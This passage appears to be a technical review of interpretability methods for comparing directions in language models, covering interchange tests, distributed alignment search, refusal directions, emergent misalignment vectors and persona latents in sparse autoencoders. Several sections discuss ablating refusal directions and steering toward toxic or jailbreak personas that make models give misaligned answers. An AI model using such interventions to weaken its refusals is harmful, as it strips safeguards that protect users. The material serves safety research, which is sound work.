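Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, derive this for the usual case $w = v = d$. The first factor is the reading, which is how far base and source differ along the readout. The second is the effect of a unit step along the displacement. Two directions are interchangeable if

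$$(w_1 \cdot \Delta)(g \cdot v_1) = (w_2 \cdot \Delta)(g \cdot v_2)$$

for every pair of inputs and every measure of the output. Fix one base and one measure, and vary the source. The effects then stay constant, so the readings must be proportional, $w_1 \cdot \Delta = c\,(w_2 \cdot \Delta)$. Putting this back into the equation gives $g \cdot v_2 = c\,(g \cdot v_1)$ for every measure. The number $c$ is only a matter of scale, since multiplying $w$ by a number and dividing $v$ by it leaves the interchange unchanged. Interchangeable directions must therefore have both equal readings and equal effects, which are the two weaker criteria of the previous sections.

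In the small model with two numbers $x_1$ and $x_2$, the directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ can pass either part without the other:

| Numbers in the texts | Later layers use | Equal readings | Equal effects | Interchangeable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always equal | $x_1$ | Yes | No | No |
| Vary independently | $x_1 + x_2$ | No | Yes | No |
| Always equal | $x_1 + x_2$ | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the last row, the model keeps two copies of one variable in perpendicular directions. Copying along either direction produces only half the effect of copying the whole activation, so two directions can be interchangeable even though neither carries the whole variable.

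The average effect over many pairs is a much weaker test, because two directions can have different readings and effects but the same product. In an example from Tanyel and Ayvaz, base and source differ by $(1, 0)$ and the gradient is $(1, 1)$. The reading and the effect are both 1 along $(1, 0)$, while along $(0.71, 0.71)$ the reading is 0.71 and the effect is 1.41, so both products are 1. But on a pair that differs by $(0, 1)$, an interchange along $(1, 0)$ does nothing and one along $(0.71, 0.71)$ changes the output by 1.

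Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that when the gradient has the same direction for every pair, the mean difference in activations and the gradient direction have the same average effect to first order, whatever the angle between them. Comparing average effects can't distinguish the two directions in this case. A useful comparison measures the effect on each pair separately and includes inputs that differ in ways other than the concept.

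### Distributed alignment search

To judge whether an interchange had the right effect, researchers need to predict that effect. They can do so using causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes a more complex system. They write an algorithm with named variables, change a variable in it, make the corresponding interchange in the network, and check whether the algorithm and the network give the same answer. The share of matching answers is the interchange accuracy.

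*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses a task with four objects, split into a first pair and a last pair. The answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The proposed algorithm checks whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. For AABB, both pairs match, so it answers "true". If the result for the first pair is taken from ABCC instead, the algorithm compares "different" with "same" and answers "false". A network that works this way should also switch to "false" on AABB when researchers replace the part of its activation that holds the first comparison with the same part from its run on ABCC.

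Earlier studies looked for such variables in sets of individual neurons. Geiger and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to find directions along which interchanges give the predicted answers, without changing the network. The best interchange accuracy for the two comparisons was 1.00 with DAS and 0.73 with alignments restricted to individual neurons.

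Perfect interchange accuracy doesn't guarantee that a variable is labeled correctly. In a second experiment, a language model judged whether one sentence implied another that differed by a single word, such as "car" in place of "taxi". DAS found directions that seemed to encode whether the first word implied the second, again with an accuracy of 1.00. But Geiger and colleagues could split these directions into a part for each word's identity, with accuracy up to 0.98. The model had stored the two words and could compute their relation from them later. The same check on the four-object network gave chance accuracy, so that network did represent the comparison itself.

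DAS can also find structure that the network did not learn in training. When Geiger and colleagues applied it to networks with random weights, interchange accuracy stayed at chance in small networks but rose once the hidden layer was far larger than the input. They describe this control as reassuring, but language models have very wide layers, so the result is also a reason to run a random-weight control on each model.

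Comparing two directions requires looking at individual swaps, because two directions that each have an interchange accuracy of 75% may disagree on as many as half the pairs. The variable may also need more than one dimension, so two directions that aren't interchangeable could both be parts of it. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) presents a later version of the method that learns how many dimensions to use.

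### Dormant pathways

An interchange can have the predicted effect through a part of the network that does nothing in ordinary runs. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows this with a network that copies its input. The network turns the number $x$ into the activation $(x, 0, x)$, then adds twice the second coordinate to the third, so the output is $x$. In ordinary runs, the third coordinate alone determines the output. The first is disconnected, because it varies with the input but does not affect the output. The second is dormant, because it is always zero but changing it would change the output.

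Copying along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ gives a reading of $(x_s - x)/\sqrt{2}$, which comes entirely from the disconnected coordinate, and an effect of $\sqrt{2}$, which comes entirely from the dormant one. Their product is $x_s - x$, the same as for the third coordinate. This direction and the third coordinate therefore pass the test of interchangeability, even though they are perpendicular and the network never uses this direction unless someone intervenes.

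Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 small. When a sentence names Mary and John and then breaks off after "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model scores "Mary" above "John", partly because it encodes whether the repeated name came first or second. The researchers used DAS to find one direction for this order in a feed-forward layer and another in the residual stream, then copied the values along each direction between sentences with the names in opposite orders. The table shows how much this reduced the right name's lead over the wrong one (above 100%, the wrong name led on average) and how often the model then scored the wrong name higher.

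| What was copied | Preference removed | Wrong name chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Whole feed-forward activation | −8% | 0% |
| Learned direction in it | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part of that direction that the output weights use | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in it | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Only the part of that direction that the output weights use | 127.5% | 63.1% |

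Copying the whole feed-forward activation slightly strengthened the model's preference for the right answer, while copying only one direction in it removed almost half of that preference. Removing the part of the direction that doesn't affect the layer's output eliminated most of this effect. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion and argue that directions in the residual stream are less prone to it.

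Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the "illusion" label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They split the toy network's third coordinate, which everyone accepts as the real signal, in the same way. Copying along the part that the output weights use, $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, kept only 20% of the effect, so by the same test the real signal would also count as an illusion.

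That 20% comes from leaving the vector at its reduced length. An interchange along a line needs a unit vector, and using one restores the full effect. (A footnote in the reply says that rescaling would make the loss larger, but it makes the loss smaller.) The disconnected-plus-dormant direction also regains its full effect, because the toy network has a single output and the part of each direction that affects the output lies along the same line. So the reply is right that this test can't single out the illusory direction in the toy network, though its calculation is wrong. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the hidden layer would swap the roles of the two directions.

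The evidence from GPT-2 is harder to dismiss. Wu and colleagues argue that choosing the wrong name in 4.2% of cases amounts to finding nothing. Makelov and colleagues answer that several parts of the model contribute to the choice, so a partial shift can still matter. But if the feed-forward layer did contribute, copying its whole activation should have shifted the preference in the same direction, and it didn't. Wu and colleagues' reply is more convincing on a second task, recalling facts, because Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on a single pair of facts. Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the conference version of the original paper, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024).

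Tanyel and Ayvaz use the comparison with the whole activation as a general check. To first order, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so copying one part can have a larger effect than copying the whole only if the rest would move the output back. A training loss that rewards larger effects favours such parts. At the last activation before the output, DAS directions for sentiment in six small models had 2.0 to 4.8 times the effect of copying the whole activation. Changing the loss to target the network's own effect removed most of the excess. The excess occurred in the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues' learned direction also had a larger effect than the whole activation. Two DAS directions may differ in strength simply because their training losses differ, so researchers should report both effects relative to copying the whole activation.

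### Representational independence

Ablating a unit vector $\mu$ leaves the score along any perpendicular direction $r$ unchanged at that layer, but it also changes what later layers compute. The next layer adds some function $F(x)$ to the activation. If $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of $F$, the ablation changes the next activation's score along $r$ by approximately

$$-(\mu \cdot x)\; r^\top J \mu .$$

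Ablating $\mu$ leaves the next layer's component along $r$ unchanged for every activation only if $r^\top J \mu = 0$, which can fail even when $r$ and $\mu$ are orthogonal. For example, if $\mu$ represents "this request is dangerous" and the next layer uses it to add "refuse" along $r$, ablating $\mu$ also reduces the component along $r$.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, observed this with two perpendicular refusal directions. Ablating either one made the other weaker in later layers. They therefore define a stricter notion. Two directions $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are representationally independent if, at every layer $\ell$,

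$$\cos\big(x^{(\ell)}, \lambda\big) = \cos\big(\tilde{x}^{(\ell)}_{\mu}, \lambda\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \cos\big(x^{(\ell)}, \mu\big) = \cos\big(\tilde{x}^{(\ell)}_{\lambda}, \mu\big),$$

where $\tilde{x}^{(\ell)}_{\mu}$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ when $\mu$ has been ablated at every layer up to and including that one.

Exact equality is almost impossible, partly because the definition uses cosines and ablation shortens the activation. If $\mu$ accounts for 10% of the activation's squared length, removing it raises the cosine with $\lambda$ by about 5% even when $\lambda \cdot x$ stays the same. In practice, independence means the changes in cosine are small. Wollschläger and colleagues measured these changes on harmful requests, only at the last token.

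*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* reports several directions that affect refusal and are approximately independent of one another and of the mean difference. The directions found later had weaker effects. All the models tested also had cones of up to five dimensions, meaning sets of weighted sums $\sum_i \lambda_i b_i$ with weights $\lambda_i \ge 0$, in which the directions generally affect refusal. The paper concludes that several distinct mechanisms produce refusals.

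The cones are weaker evidence for more than one refusal variable than the independent directions are. Suppose the model had a single refusal variable along $\hat{g}$. One could choose five perpendicular vectors that each have a cosine of $1/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.45$ with $\hat{g}$, and adding any positive combination of them would increase refusal. Ablating one of the five would remove only 20% of the variable, so we would expect weak ablation effects at the edges of a large cone if there were only one variable. Wollschläger and colleagues did find that the weakest directions lost much of their effect as they added dimensions to the cone. The independent directions are stronger evidence because they hardly influence each other, which a single variable doesn't easily explain.

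Even so, independent directions may represent the same concept. If a model computes danger twice, in parallel, from the same words, ablating one copy doesn't change the other. Both copies would have the same readings and could have the same effects. Representational independence is therefore evidence about whether two mechanisms are separate. To find out whether they carry the same content, we have to compare their readings on varied inputs.

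### Ablating one model's direction in another

Fine-tuned copies of one model share its coordinates, so a direction from one copy can be ablated in another. In 2025 Soligo, Turner and colleagues tried this on emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, starts to behave badly on unrelated questions. They extracted a misalignment direction from such models as a difference of means. Directions from models trained on different data mostly had cosines above 0.8, and ablating one model's direction in other models also reduced their misalignment.

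*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that ablating the direction at every layer cut the share of misaligned answers in one of these models from 17% to 0.25%. It also notes that all the models came from one released model, so the agreement has been shown across datasets and fine-tuning methods but not across base models.

A high cosine between two directions already predicts much of the success of a cross-ablation. If a model's misalignment lies along $b$ and the imported direction $a$ has a cosine of 0.8 with $b$, ablating $a$ leaves $1 - 0.8^2 = 36\%$ of the component along $b$. Cross-ablation is therefore most informative when its result disagrees with the cosine.

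In one such case from the same work, a minimal fine-tune adds multiples of a single vector to the residual stream. This vector had a cosine of only 0.04 with the misalignment direction, and removing that direction from it reduced misalignment only from 17% to 13%. Yet the misalignment direction was still necessary for the fine-tune to have its effect. Later layers apparently turn the added vector into a component along the misalignment direction, so the two vectors belong to successive steps of one process.

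In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison to more varied training data in Olmo-3.1-32B and Qwen2.5-32B. They also rewrote some datasets as code while keeping the content.

| Model | Training data of the two fine-tuned copies | Mean cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical advice, financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Financial advice, insecure code | 0.18 |
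| Olmo | Medical advice, insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | Medical advice, unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice, the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Medical advice, unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 |

Directions from two datasets with different content but a similar format were closer to each other than directions from the same medical advice in two formats. By the test suggested earlier for prompt formats, these directions reflect the format at least as much as the misalignment. Some of the low cosine similarities may be due to noise, because models trained on code-format data gave fewer misaligned answers to extract a direction from.

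Li and colleagues then ablated directions in the Olmo copy trained on medical advice. Ablating its own direction cut misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%, but ablating the direction from the insecure-code copy raised them to 15.28%. They conclude that a shared misalignment direction may not exist across all settings.

The two directions are not interchangeable in this model. The rise in misalignment is odd, though, because ablating an unrelated direction should leave it roughly unchanged. The insecure-code direction may have carried something that reduced misalignment in the medical model, or removing almost any prominent direction may damage the model's good behaviour. Ablating random directions, and directions along which the activations vary about as much as along the insecure-code direction, would help distinguish these explanations. Importing the financial-advice direction, with its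 cosine of 0.77, would have been a useful positive control.

Directions can also share their causes. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) traced each fine-tuned model's misalignment direction to the attention heads that contribute to it, by inserting the fine-tuned heads' outputs into the original model. Three of the five highest-ranked heads were the same in every fine-tuned model. This suggests a shared mechanism, unless these heads contribute strongly to nearly every direction.

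### Selective effects in two kinds of refusal

If two directions are interchangeable, no behaviour can respond to one and not the other, so selective effects are good evidence that the directions differ. Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, looked for such effects in Gemma-2-9B-IT, which refuses both harmful requests and questions about itself, such as what its system prompt says. They trained one linear classifier to separate harmful requests from neutral questions and another to separate self-related questions from neutral ones. The two weight vectors had a cosine of 0.252, an angle of about 75 degrees.

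The angle means little by itself, because with only ten training prompts per category, two estimates of the same direction could differ by that much. The interventions are more informative, though they used other vectors. Khindkar and Povarova switched off SAE latents that were more active on one category than on neutral questions. With the latents for harmful requests switched off, the model refused fewer harmful requests but as many self-related questions as before. Switching off the latents for self-related questions had almost exactly the opposite effect.

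They also added the mean difference for harmful requests while the model processed self-related questions. The model still refused, but words such as "harmful" and "illegal" rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens, compared with 1.13 to 2.16 for random vectors of the same size. When they instead added the mean difference for self-related questions while the model processed harmful requests, phrases such as "language model" in its refusals rose from 0.21 to 2.75, compared with 0.22 for a random vector. So each vector pushed the wording toward its own category's style of refusal.

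Khindkar and Povarova treat the difference between the two tests as a separate finding and put it at about tenfold, but the rises, 7.8 and 2.5, differ only about threefold. Relative to the starting rates, the second test shows the larger rise, thirteenfold compared with fourfold in the first. The tests count different words, so they may not support any claim about which direction is stronger.

The paper also argues that the model has two separate refusal circuits rather than two detectors that feed one shared circuit. The evidence doesn't settle this, because two detectors with a shared output would show the same selectivity, since switching off one would leave the other working. In a late layer, switching off the latents for harmful requests also affected responses to self-related questions, which fits a shared final stage at least as well as it fits separate circuits.

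### Causal connection without identity

One direction can control a behaviour by changing another direction's effect on it. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) extracted a direction for a compliant persona and a direction for refusal in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The cosine between the two directions was −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen. Steering toward the compliant persona greatly reduced refusals, though over half of Llama's answers became incoherent. Adding the refusal direction before the layer where they steered the persona didn't restore refusals, but adding it after that layer partly restored them. Zhong and Li conclude that the model still computes the refusal and that the persona blocks its expression in late layers.

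They rule out simple cancellation because the cosines are far from −1. That conclusion is slightly too strong, since 18 or 28% of a strong push toward compliance still points against refusal, which could explain part of the drop.

The main evidence comes from injecting the persona direction and then removing it at different layers. Removing it two layers after the injection largely restored refusals in Llama and fully restored them in Qwen, while removing a random direction at that layer had no such effect. The persona's influence therefore still depended on its own direction at that point and had not yet passed entirely into other directions. The other two removals are less informative because their results follow from the design. Removing the direction at the injection layer restored refusals almost to the original level because it undid the injection, and removing it two layers earlier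 did nothing because the direction had not yet been added. Every condition except the baseline injects the persona, so it is less clear whether the persona plays the same part in an unsteered model.

A simple formula captures the proposed relation. Let $h$ be the strength of the computed refusal, $p$ the strength of the compliant persona between 0 and 1, and

$$z = h\,(1 - p)$$

the refusal that reaches the output. Raising $p$ lowers $z$, and so does lowering $h$, so steering along either direction can change refusals by the same amount. But the readings differ. A harmful and a harmless request under the same persona differ in $h$ and not in $p$, while the same request under two personas differs in $p$ and not in $h$. Copying the value of $p$ between the harmful and the harmless request would therefore change nothing, and copying the value of $h$ would change the refusal unless $p$ is 1.

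## Matching a direction to sparse autoencoder features: the case of personas

If two "evil persona" vectors match the same SAE latent, they probably represent the same concept, provided that the latent recurs when the SAE is retrained. The latent's label then suggests what that concept is. Many latents don't recur, because training the same SAE from a different random start gives a partly different set. A match is therefore good evidence only if the vector and the latent agree in direction, activity and effect, and if a similar latent appears in other SAEs.

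### Cosine, activity and effect

Researchers can measure the cosine between a vector and a latent's decoder vector, correlate the vector's scores with the latent's activity over many texts, or check whether steering or ablation has the same effect with both. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, made all three comparisons between pairs of latents in image-processing networks. Li trained five SAEs on the same layer, each from a different random seed, and paired the latents of every two SAEs to maximize the total cosine between their decoder vectors.

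At each token, a latent with activity $z$ and decoder vector $d$ adds $z\,d$ to the rebuilt activation. Let $c$ be the cosine between the decoder vectors of two latents, $\rho$ the cosine between their activities over all tokens, and $r$ the overall size of the second latent's activity relative to the first's. The squared difference between what the two latents add, as a share of what the first adds, is

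$$\frac{\sum \lVert z'd' - z\,d\rVert^2}{\sum z^2} = 1 + r^2 - 2\,r\,c\,\rho .$$

Li counted two ablations as having the same effect if the squared difference between their effects on the network's output was at most 0.25 times the squared size of the first effect. If we apply the same limit to the formula, a pair can pass only if $c\rho$ is at least 0.87, because the right-hand side is smallest when $r = c\rho$, where it equals $1 - (c\rho)^2$. Many studies call two latents the same if their decoder cosine is at least 0.7, but a pair with a cosine of exactly 0.7 would fail this test even if both latents were active on exactly the same tokens.

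| Network and layer | Latents per SAE | Latents active per token | Pairs with the same ablation effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 552 | 12% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 223 | 41% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 76 | 70% |

None of the pairs passed when Li shuffled them. The settings differ in too many ways to tell why the pass rates vary so much, and the rates may be different for language models.

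The best rule based on cosines alone required a decoder cosine of at least 0.96 and an encoder cosine of at least 0.71, and it mispredicted 57 to 86 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. A rule based on the formula mispredicted 23 to 34. The formula still mispredicted one pair on new images. That pair's two latents added nearly the same thing at their own layer, with an error of 0.18, but the error at the output was 0.45. Later layers can amplify a small difference, so measuring the effect directly is still the safest test.

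Comparing activity is harder when one side is an ordinary vector, because its dot product with the activation varies on every token, whereas a latent is zero on most of them. Suppose the dot products follow a normal distribution with variance 1, and a latent uses the same direction but is active only on the highest 1%, in proportion to how far they exceed the threshold. The covariance of the two scores is 0.01 and the standard deviation of the latent's activity is 0.046, so their correlation is only 0.22. A low correlation over ordinary text is therefore weak evidence of a mismatch. It's better to compare a probe's dot product with that of the latent's encoder vector before the ReLU, because both are readouts and neither has a threshold.

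### When one vector matches many latents

A dense vector, such as a mean difference, may correspond to several latents at once. Let $v = d_1 + \dots + d_k$, where the decoder vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular. The dot product of $v$ with each of them is 1, and the length of $v$ is $\sqrt{k}$, so

$$\cos(v, d_i) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{k}} .$$

An equal sum of 6 perpendicular latents has a cosine of 0.41 with each, and an equal sum of 35 has a cosine of 0.17. The squared cosines add up to 1 even if the weights are unequal. So if a vector consists only of perpendicular latents and its highest cosine with any of them is 0.4, it must combine at least seven.

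That last condition often fails. If a vector is the sum of one latent and an unrelated component almost six times as long, its cosine with that latent is also 0.17. We therefore can't tell from the cosine whether a concept is spread over 35 latents or the vector is a single latent mixed with a lot of formatting and sampling noise.

Latents are also not perpendicular in practice. If every pair has a cosine of $q$, the equal sum has a cosine of

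$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + (k-1)\,q}{k}}$$

with each. For $q = 0.1$, it takes 15 latents to bring this down to 0.4, and no number of them brings it below 0.32. A cosine of 0.17 would then require unequal weights or material from outside the group.

The obvious remedy is to match the vector to a group of latents and measure its cosine with the space their decoder vectors span. In their benchmark, Appapogu and colleagues took the 16 latents whose activity best separated examples with a concept from examples without it. They used the 16 decoder vectors as the basis of a subspace in one method and used one latent at a time in another. If a vector has a cosine of 0.17 with each of 16 mutually perpendicular decoder vectors, its cosine with their subspace is $\sqrt{16 \times 0.17^2} = 0.68$.

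The more latents a group contains, the more easily a direction matches it by chance. If we take a dictionary of 17,920 random directions in 3,584 dimensions and choose the 16 closest to a random vector, the vector's cosine with the subspace they span is already about 0.2. With 3,584 linearly independent latents, the cosine is 1 for any vector. Researchers should therefore fix the group size beforehand and, for comparison, run the same selection on vectors from shuffled labels.

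### Splitting, merging and absorption

Which latents an SAE contains depends on the size of its dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier finding of feature splitting, where one latent for base64 (a way of writing binary data as text) was replaced in a larger SAE by separate latents for letters, digits and encoded text. If each new latent is the sum of the general concept and an equally long specific part, all perpendicular to one another, its cosine with the general concept is 0.71. The average of the three latents has a cosine of 0.87, because averaging shrinks the specific parts relative to the shared one. So after splitting, a vector for the general concept may match the group's average better than any single latent.

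Larger dictionaries also merge concepts. Leask and colleagues give the example of images with three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can learn six latents, one for each colour and shape, and activate two for each image. A larger one can learn a latent for each of the nine combinations, such as "blue square", and activate only one for each image, which reduces the penalty on active latents. The decoder vector for "blue square" would have a cosine of $1/\sqrt{2} = 0.71$ with both "blue" and "square". This is just above the usual threshold of 0.7, so the merged latent would count as the same as either of its parts.

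Leask and colleagues looked for merged latents in real models by training a second SAE on the decoder vectors of the first. The second SAE broke down a latent for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They also inserted latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Some of these latents improved the reconstruction, so the smaller SAE had missed some information altogether. If a vector has no match, the dictionary may be too small to contain the concept.

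In feature absorption, a specific latent activates in place of a general one on some inputs that fit both. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) gives the example of a latent for words that start with L. If the SAE also has a latent for "lion", the general latent may stay inactive on that word, since the specific one can encode both the word and its first letter.

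| What happened | Decoder cosine with the general concept | Activity |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting | Lower for each new latent | Each new latent covers some of the cases |
| Merging | Lower | Only when both concepts are present |
| Absorption | Can stay high | Missing on particular words |

### Latents from different training runs

Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed. They matched latents between the SAEs twice, once by encoder vectors and once by decoder vectors, and called a latent shared if it got the same partner both times with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each matching. In a feed-forward layer of Llama 3 8B, 30% of latents were shared between SAEs with about 131,000 latents each. In Pythia-160M, a much smaller model, 42% were shared between SAEs with 32,768 latents each. Even with nine seeds, about 35% of the latents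 in the smaller model appeared in only one SAE.

Overlap was lower with larger dictionaries and higher with longer training. It was also higher for older SAE designs that penalise total activity than for TopK designs, which allow a fixed number of active latents.

Some latents without a close match were still interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and a language model could use that description to predict its activity well (a score of 0.865, where 1 is perfect). Yet the latent it was matched with in the other SAE had a similarity of just 0.10. A convincing label therefore doesn't show that a latent would appear in another training run.

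Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, reach a more favourable conclusion. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, and counted how often each latent reappeared with a cosine of at least 0.7. On average, latents reappeared about 75% of the time. Most reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group in almost none. The unstable latents were active less often and tended to respond to surface features such as word fragments. Removing them did little harm to the reconstruction or the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones.

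They also found that unstable latents from different runs lie in similar subspaces, so an SAE may learn a different set of axes for the same region each time. This explanation is plausible, but the subspaces are large, with an effective dimension of about 60% of the whole space. A random subspace of that size would already contain about 60% of any vector's squared length on average.

Li's results suggest that sharing a subspace isn't enough. For latents without a close partner, Li tried to rebuild their contribution from a weighted sum of the contributions of all the second SAE's latents. In each setting, at most 11 of the 544 to 2,048 pairs then passed the test of equal effects. The second SAE's latents may span the right directions but be active at the wrong times.

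A latent is therefore a reasonable reference point if it reappears in SAEs trained from different seeds, but not if only one SAE contains it. Similarity between SAEs can mislead if they share a seed. The developers of Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection of SAEs, told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in it started from the same seed. A latent that matches across layers of Gemma Scope may match partly because of that shared seed.

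### Taking a vector apart

When a steering vector is fed into an SAE, latents can become active because of the encoder's offsets rather than the vector itself. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, tested a vector for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, in Gemma 2 2B. The two most active latents had activities of 95.0 and 36.3. A vector of zeros gave the same two latents activities of 89.1 and 35.9, so nearly all of the apparent decomposition came from the offsets. The offsets cancel a component that all activations share, but a steering vector computed as a difference between activations doesn't contain that component.

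Rescaling the vector doesn't solve this problem or a second one, which is that latents can't be negative. About half of the relevant latents (51.2%) were more active on the prompts that discouraged corrigibility. The vector should therefore reduce them, but the SAE gives them an activation of zero. One of these latents had a cosine of −0.82 with a latent that was rarely active on either kind of prompt. Moving away from the first means moving toward the second, so the second, unrelated latent appeared to be part of the vector. Matching by decoder cosine has the same weakness, because the negative of the first latent's vector has a cosine of 0.82 with the second's. A high cosine should count only if the latent is also active on the texts used to extract the vector.

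Mayne and colleagues propose running the SAE on the original activations and subtracting afterwards. For a mean difference this gives an exact identity. Write each activation as $x = b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j + e(x)$, where $e$ is what the SAE fails to rebuild. Then

$$\Delta\mu = \sum_j \big(\bar f_j^{\,+} - \bar f_j^{\,-}\big)\,d_j + \big(\bar e^{\,+} - \bar e^{\,-}\big) .$$

The offset cancels, and the weights may be negative. The last bracket is the part of the vector that the dictionary leaves out. If that part is large, or if steering with the sum alone works much worse than steering with $\Delta\mu$, the latents don't account for the vector.

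Another approach is to train a dictionary for the purpose. Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, paired each activation from one dataset with the most similar activation from the opposite dataset, subtracted one from the other, and trained a small SAE on the differences. They then steered with each decoder vector and had a language model describe the change. A vector for unsafe answers contained parts related to refusal, and removing them changed the model's behaviour as expected.

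Their SAE can use the same opposite activation in many pairs, so the average of the paired differences may not equal the mean difference they set out to explain. The parts are useful for finding what a particular vector mixes together, but they also belong to one dataset, which makes them less suitable as a common reference for vectors from different studies.

### Persona vectors

Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, automated the extraction of vectors for character traits such as evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. The researchers supply the trait's name and a short description. A language model writes opposing system instructions, questions that could bring out the trait, and a scoring guide. The model under study answers the questions under both kinds of instruction, a second model scores the answers, and the pipeline keeps only those that show or avoid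 the trait as instructed. The persona vector is the mean activation over the answers that show the trait minus the mean activation over those that avoid it.

Chen and colleagues measured how far fine-tuning had moved a model's average activation along each trait's vector. This movement correlated with how strongly the model then showed the trait, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.97. But movement along one trait's vector also predicted a different trait, with correlations between 0.34 and 0.86. The vectors therefore measure something specific to each trait, but probably also a general shift toward bad behaviour that several traits share.

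"Persona Vectors" compares persona vectors with the decoder vectors of a sparse autoencoder and finds latents for narrower concepts, such as cruelty for the evil vector. This fits the view that a dense vector is a sum of latents.

A later comparison gave much lower cosines than earlier work, where the highest came close to 0.4. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, used a crosscoder, a kind of SAE with one dictionary for two models, to find what changes when a model is fine-tuned. In Qwen2.5-7B trained on risky financial advice, one latent clearly controlled misalignment, since adding its vector made answers worse and subtracting it made them better. They then computed an evil persona vector by Chen and colleagues' method. The best match between latents and persona directions had cosines of 0.171 for "toxic" and 0.175 for "refusal".

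A cosine of 0.17 is well above chance, since the best of 17,920 random directions would have a cosine of only about 0.07 with the vector. But the match isn't specific, because refusal matches about as well as toxicity, and the two should be quite different personas. This is true whether the two figures compare one latent with two persona vectors or two latents with one, which is unclear from the paper.

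Kassem and colleagues suggest that their latent combines many misaligned behaviours and that the latents in earlier work were narrower. This can't be the whole explanation, because combining the parts of a persona should raise the cosine. Suppose the evil vector is an equal sum of six perpendicular parts. Each part alone has a cosine of 0.41 with it, and a latent that merged all six would have a cosine of 1. That latent would need about 200 further parts from outside the persona to bring its cosine down to 0.17.

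A simpler account is that the latent and the persona vector overlap, but neither is a broader version of the other. Two sums of six parts each that share just one part have a cosine of $1/6 = 0.17$. Kassem and colleagues found that a larger dictionary, with about 114,000 latents, split their latent into roughly six, each linked to a different harmful behaviour. To test this account, one could compute the cosine of the evil vector with each of the six latents and with their subspace.

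### Toxic and sarcastic personas

OpenAI researchers found persona latents without starting from a named trait. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used an SAE with 2.1 million latents to compare GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning on bad advice or insecure code. They took the 1,000 latents whose activity rose most on 44 test questions, steered the model with each, and kept the ten that changed misalignment most.

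The strongest latent, named the toxic persona, was active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Several others concerned sarcasm, including sarcastic advice, satire in reported speech and sarcastic fictional characters. Adding any of these latents makes GPT-4o more misaligned, so they all do the same thing if the misalignment score is the only measure.

Wang and colleagues computed the cosines between the latents' decoder vectors to check whether the latents were one concept under several labels. The latents were much more similar to each other than random ones, with the highest cosines among the kinds of sarcasm, but they were not equivalent. A finer measure of behaviour also supports treating them as distinct. Steering with the toxic persona latent made the model recommend more illegal actions but not state more falsehoods, while steering with the satire latent could produce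 falsehoods.

The fine-tuned models didn't match any single latent either. Those trained on obviously wrong advice had more activity in the latent for sarcastic fiction and gave more absurd answers. Those trained on subtly wrong advice had more activity in a latent for understatement. A dense "misalignment vector" from one of these models is therefore probably a weighted sum of several personas, with weights that depend on the training data. Two such vectors can have a fairly high cosine similarity because both include the toxic persona, yet differ in how much sarcasm they add.

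All of these results come from one SAE. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the search in four open models with public SAEs and found similar latents in all four, for jailbreak personas, sarcasm and manipulation. The most effective one, in Gemma 3 27B, made the model give misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning.

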